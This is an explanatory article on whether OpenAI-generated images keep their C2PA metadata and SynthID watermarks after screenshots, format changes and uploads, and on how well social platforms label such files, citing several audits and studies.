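OpenAI's image check almost certainly doesn't search stored records. OpenAI lists only C2PA metadata and SynthID watermarks as signals for images, and the API returns one result for each. OpenAI's page for the public tool likewise lists the possible results as C2PA metadata, a SynthID watermark or no supported signal. OpenAI also warns that the check can miss an OpenAI image when the metadata is gone and the watermark has degraded, whereas a search of stored records could still find it.

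OpenAI has not explained why it left the search tool out of OpenAI Verify. It may worry about false matches, or it may no longer run the tool. Someone who checks a screenshot of a GPT-4o image from 2025 with OpenAI Verify will normally get "not detected", and OpenAI's help page offers no way to ask the company to search its records.

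## What is left after an image is copied or posted?

A screenshot has no C2PA metadata because the metadata is stored beside the pixels in the original image file. A phone taking a screenshot copies only what is on the display into a new file.

Converting an image to another format often has the same effect. The software turns the original file into pixels and writes them to a new file, such as a JPEG instead of a PNG. Even if it copied the manifest, a validator would reject it, because the hash in the manifest matches only the old file's bytes. To keep a valid record, the software would have to write and sign a new manifest that refers to the old one. Social media platforms have the same problem whenever they shrink or compress an upload. They may also have a good reason to remove metadata, because it can reveal where someone took a photograph.

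A PNG file consists of blocks called chunks. The forum post *Are C2PA metadata chunks intentionally stripped from images uploaded to ChatGPT?* describes an OpenAI image that was uploaded back into a chat. The copy there had only header, pixel and end-marker chunks, which are all that software needs to display an ordinary PNG.

OpenAI has acknowledged these losses since early 2024, when VentureBeat quoted the company's help site: "most social media platforms today remove metadata from uploaded images". So when OpenAI made its promise in March 2025, it already expected most images that people posted to lose their metadata. In May 2026 it listed uploads, downloads, format changes, resizing and screenshots as ways to lose or break the metadata.

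People can also remove metadata on purpose to hide where an image came from. Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026) point out in *From Forensics to Ecosystems* that platforms could deter this only by treating missing metadata as suspicious. That would be unfair to photographers unless nearly all real pictures had signed metadata too.

### Two images and a screenshot

Suppose someone made one picture with GPT-4o in March 2025 and another with ChatGPT in June 2026, after OpenAI announced SynthID. Both are then copied or posted in the same ordinary ways.

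| What happens to the picture | What OpenAI Verify could find in the 2025 picture | What it could find in the 2026 picture |
|---|---|---|
| Its maker downloads it from ChatGPT | C2PA metadata, if the manifest is valid | C2PA metadata and SynthID |
| A friend takes a screenshot | Nothing | Probably SynthID |
| The friend posts the screenshot and a stranger saves it | Nothing | SynthID, unless cropping or compression has weakened it too much |

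Only OpenAI's internal search could still link the stranger's copy of the 2025 picture to ChatGPT. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) judged in the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication* that fingerprint searches of this kind cannot give high-confidence results and are expensive at scale, but they saw a use for such searches in high-stakes manual investigations.

Even if the watermark survives in the 2026 picture, the manifest's details, such as the date, are gone. To recover them, Young and colleagues recommend putting an ID in the watermark that software can use to find a stored copy of the signed manifest. OpenAI describes its metadata and watermark as complementary signals, but it has not announced such a lookup.

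The maker could also post the original file instead of a screenshot. The platform would then receive the metadata and could use it to label the post, even if it later deleted the metadata. This is the public's best chance of learning the origin of the 2025 picture.

### Do platforms label OpenAI's files?

A label may be missing because the AI company added no metadata, the platform deleted the metadata without reading it, or the platform read the metadata but showed no label.

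For *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), Washington Post reporters made a video with Sora in October 2025 and confirmed that the file had Content Credentials issued by OpenAI before posting it on eight platforms. All eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, in a description they had to click to see. The description said "Altered or synthetic content" and did not mention AI.

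This was a single video, and Meta and Pinterest had promised to label AI images but not videos, so the missing labels are weak evidence of how those two companies would have treated a ChatGPT image. A spokesperson for Google, which owns YouTube, told The Washington Post that adoption of the standard would take time. Andrew Jenks, the executive chair of C2PA, said users must have access to information about how content was made and the industry had to keep improving its methods. OpenAI, Meta, TikTok, Snapchat and X did not respond.

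Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, ran a larger test that autumn. Over three weeks it published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. TikTok labelled content from its own AI tool but no other AI videos, and Google and Meta regularly missed content from their own generators.

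Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the results and described labelling as a work in progress. Google, LinkedIn and OpenAI did not respond. Andy Parsons of Adobe, one of the main people behind C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally. If so, some platforms chose not to show labels, but outsiders can't distinguish them from platforms that never read the metadata.

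Parsons expected more platforms to display the information in the following months, and Indicator's second audit, in March 2026, partly supports his prediction. It used more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools on the same five platforms. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 images and was the only platform that had not improved. The results depended partly on how the tester had made the file and which device he used to upload it.

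OpenAI's files did much better than these averages. According to the IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled every OpenAI image and video in the March audit. LinkedIn also recognised all of Google's files but none of Meta's. Pinterest recognised OpenAI's C2PA metadata and Meta's simpler metadata but missed Google's. The 67% scores therefore seem to come from platforms that recognised two companies' files but not the third's. Such an overall score is a poor guide to what will happen to a ChatGPT picture.

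The IPTC blamed Pinterest's gap on differences between C2PA versions, since Google used a more complex form of the metadata than OpenAI. It thought Instagram was not reading C2PA at all, and seemed instead to look for a plain, unsigned field called Digital Source Type, which Meta's generator filled in. OpenAI used the same vocabulary, but only inside its C2PA manifest. If the IPTC was right, Instagram probably labelled few or none of OpenAI's images in March, though the IPTC's note has no separate OpenAI figure for Instagram or TikTok.

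### The September 2026 upload test

The most detailed test of an OpenAI image is in *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026). Three of the researchers had also run the 2025 audit of image generators. On 21 September 2026, the team asked ten AI tools for a hyperrealistic picture or video of a person walking down a street. They got 17 files, because not every tool could make both. They checked each file for signals of its origin, posted it publicly from an empty account, and looked for automatic labels 24 hours later.

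The ChatGPT image had every invisible signal tested for. Its metadata marked it as AI-generated, the public Content Credentials tool could verify its C2PA manifest, OpenAI Verify recognised it, and Google's Gemini found a SynthID watermark. Instagram and X labelled the image, but TikTok did not, even though OpenAI had marked it. YouTube did not accept image uploads.

| OpenAI file | Instagram | TikTok | X | YouTube |
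|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image from ChatGPT | Labelled | Not labelled | Labelled | Not tested |
| Video from Sora 2 | Labelled | Not labelled | Labelled | Not labelled |

TikTok's failure is odd because the company says it uses C2PA metadata to detect AI content. It labelled the images and videos from Gemini and Grok, which also had C2PA metadata, so it may have had trouble with OpenAI's manifests. It also missed an image from Runway, another AI company, that had C2PA metadata. Rijsbosch and colleagues do not give a cause.

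Instagram's labels suggest that it has started reading C2PA metadata since March, but a label doesn't prove that a platform read the metadata. YouTube labelled a video from the generator Luma that had only a visible watermark, which may be due to the AI-detection system YouTube introduced in May. YouTube labelled every OpenAI file in March but failed to label the OpenAI video in the later test, although that was only one video.

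Across all ten tools, the platforms labelled 36 of 59 uploads, or 61%. Instagram labelled 14 of 17, TikTok 10 of 17, X 7 of 17 and YouTube 5 of 8. Two of the 17 files had no machine-readable signal for the platforms to detect, which explains some of the misses.

These were easy conditions, since the researchers posted fresh files and did nothing to hide their origin. For the other part of the study, they collected 10,722 posts by real users from the four platforms in late August, using search words such as "war", "flood" and "trump" as well as words about AI. They annotated 500 of these posts by hand. Of the 400 annotated posts from the searches on risky topics, they judged 43 to be deepfakes, meaning fakes that a viewer could take for real. Only 14 of the 43 (33%) had an AI label from the platform.

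The deepfakes with public view counts had a median of 160,000 views. Rijsbosch and colleagues could not tell which tools had made them or whether someone had removed their metadata, so the study doesn't show how many unlabelled ChatGPT images were in circulation. They counted a post as generated only when they saw clear signs of it, so they probably missed the most convincing fakes.

### What OpenAI could fix

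OpenAI is responsible for giving every file valid metadata, however the file leaves the service. It has not always done so, as the turtle picture's invalid metadata and the Sora download tests showed. The Washington Post also reported in October 2025 that the version of Sora for developers added no Content Credentials.

That gap seems to have closed. The Sora 2 video in the September 2026 test came from OpenAI's Playground, a web page for trying the models that developers use, and it had valid C2PA metadata but no detectable SynthID watermark. Because this one file had its metadata, the help page's exception for sora-2 and gpt-image-1 may concern only the watermark. Nobody has published the same check for gpt-image-1.

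OpenAI could also make its metadata easier for platforms to read. The IPTC recommends that AI companies put the Digital Source Type in both the C2PA manifest and the plain metadata field. The IPTC has an interest in promoting this vocabulary because it publishes it, but the advice is easy to follow and would help with platforms that read only one of the two. A screenshot would still remove both, and anyone could edit the plain field.

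OpenAI cannot make platforms keep the metadata or show a label. Young and colleagues want platforms to let users download an image's full manifest or open it in another tool. Jenks co-wrote the report, so this is close to a request from C2PA's leadership. TikTok already does something similar. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that when TikTok had labelled a post as AI, the downloaded file usually had new C2PA metadata recording the label. Platforms can therefore attach signed records to files they have processed, though TikTok's records do not replace OpenAI's originals.

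### How well does SynthID survive?

Unlike a C2PA hash, a watermark degrades gradually. Susser and colleagues explain that a watermark detector measures how unlikely the pattern in a file would be if the file had no watermark. Cropping leaves the detector with fewer pixels, and compression alters the ones that remain. Both weaken the evidence, and at some point the detector can no longer distinguish a marked image from an unmarked one.

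OpenAI says on its help page that its watermarks are designed to withstand light edits, cropping and screenshots, but that heavy cropping or compression can make them undetectable. It also warns that adding noise or converting an image to JPEG may make its signals harder to detect, and advises developers to test their own files.

An independent study, *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026), used OpenAI's check on images from X. Of 200 pictures made with GPT-Image-2, a successor to gpt-image-1, none had C2PA metadata, because X removes it, but 36 still had a detectable SynthID watermark.

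Most of the pictures never had a watermark, because people posted them while OpenAI was still introducing it, so the 18% detection rate doesn't measure how often the watermark survives. The first watermarked picture dates from 25 April 2026, more than three weeks before OpenAI announced SynthID. This suggests that the unnamed watermark in the April system card for Images 2.0 was SynthID.

In the same study, the check found no watermark in any of the images that AI had not made. The study's totals suggest that there were 200 of these, in which case the true false-alarm rate for similar images is probably below about 1.5%. That is reassuring for someone checking one picture, but a newsroom checking thousands could still get many false alarms.

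In the September upload test, too, most of the original signals had gone when Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their posts, except those that OpenAI's and Google's tools could detect. For the ChatGPT image, the surviving signal was presumably SynthID. The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* describes a harder case from July 2026, in which the watermark was still detectable in a hoax picture of the US senator Mitch McConnell after people had taken screenshots of it and shared them across several platforms. But successes like this are more likely to be reported than failures, because a picture whose watermark has faded looks like one that never had a watermark.

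None of these tests varied cropping or compression in controlled steps, so they don't show how much of either the watermark can survive. The stranger with the 2026 picture has a fair chance of a positive result, but nobody outside the companies can quantify that chance.

The stranger can also try a second detector. Gemini recognised the watermark in the ChatGPT image, and *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google opened a separate checking tool to the public in October. But Google's checks have made mistakes. In January, The Intercept (2026) got inconsistent answers from Gemini about a single image. Lead Stories (2026), a fact-checking site, found that Gemini could confuse results within one chat. Google said it had fixed this by 16 July.

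The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) reported in October that Google's detector had flagged five images shared by politicians as made or edited with AI, although the people who posted them denied it. Google then updated the detector. These errors involved Google's tools, not OpenAI Verify.
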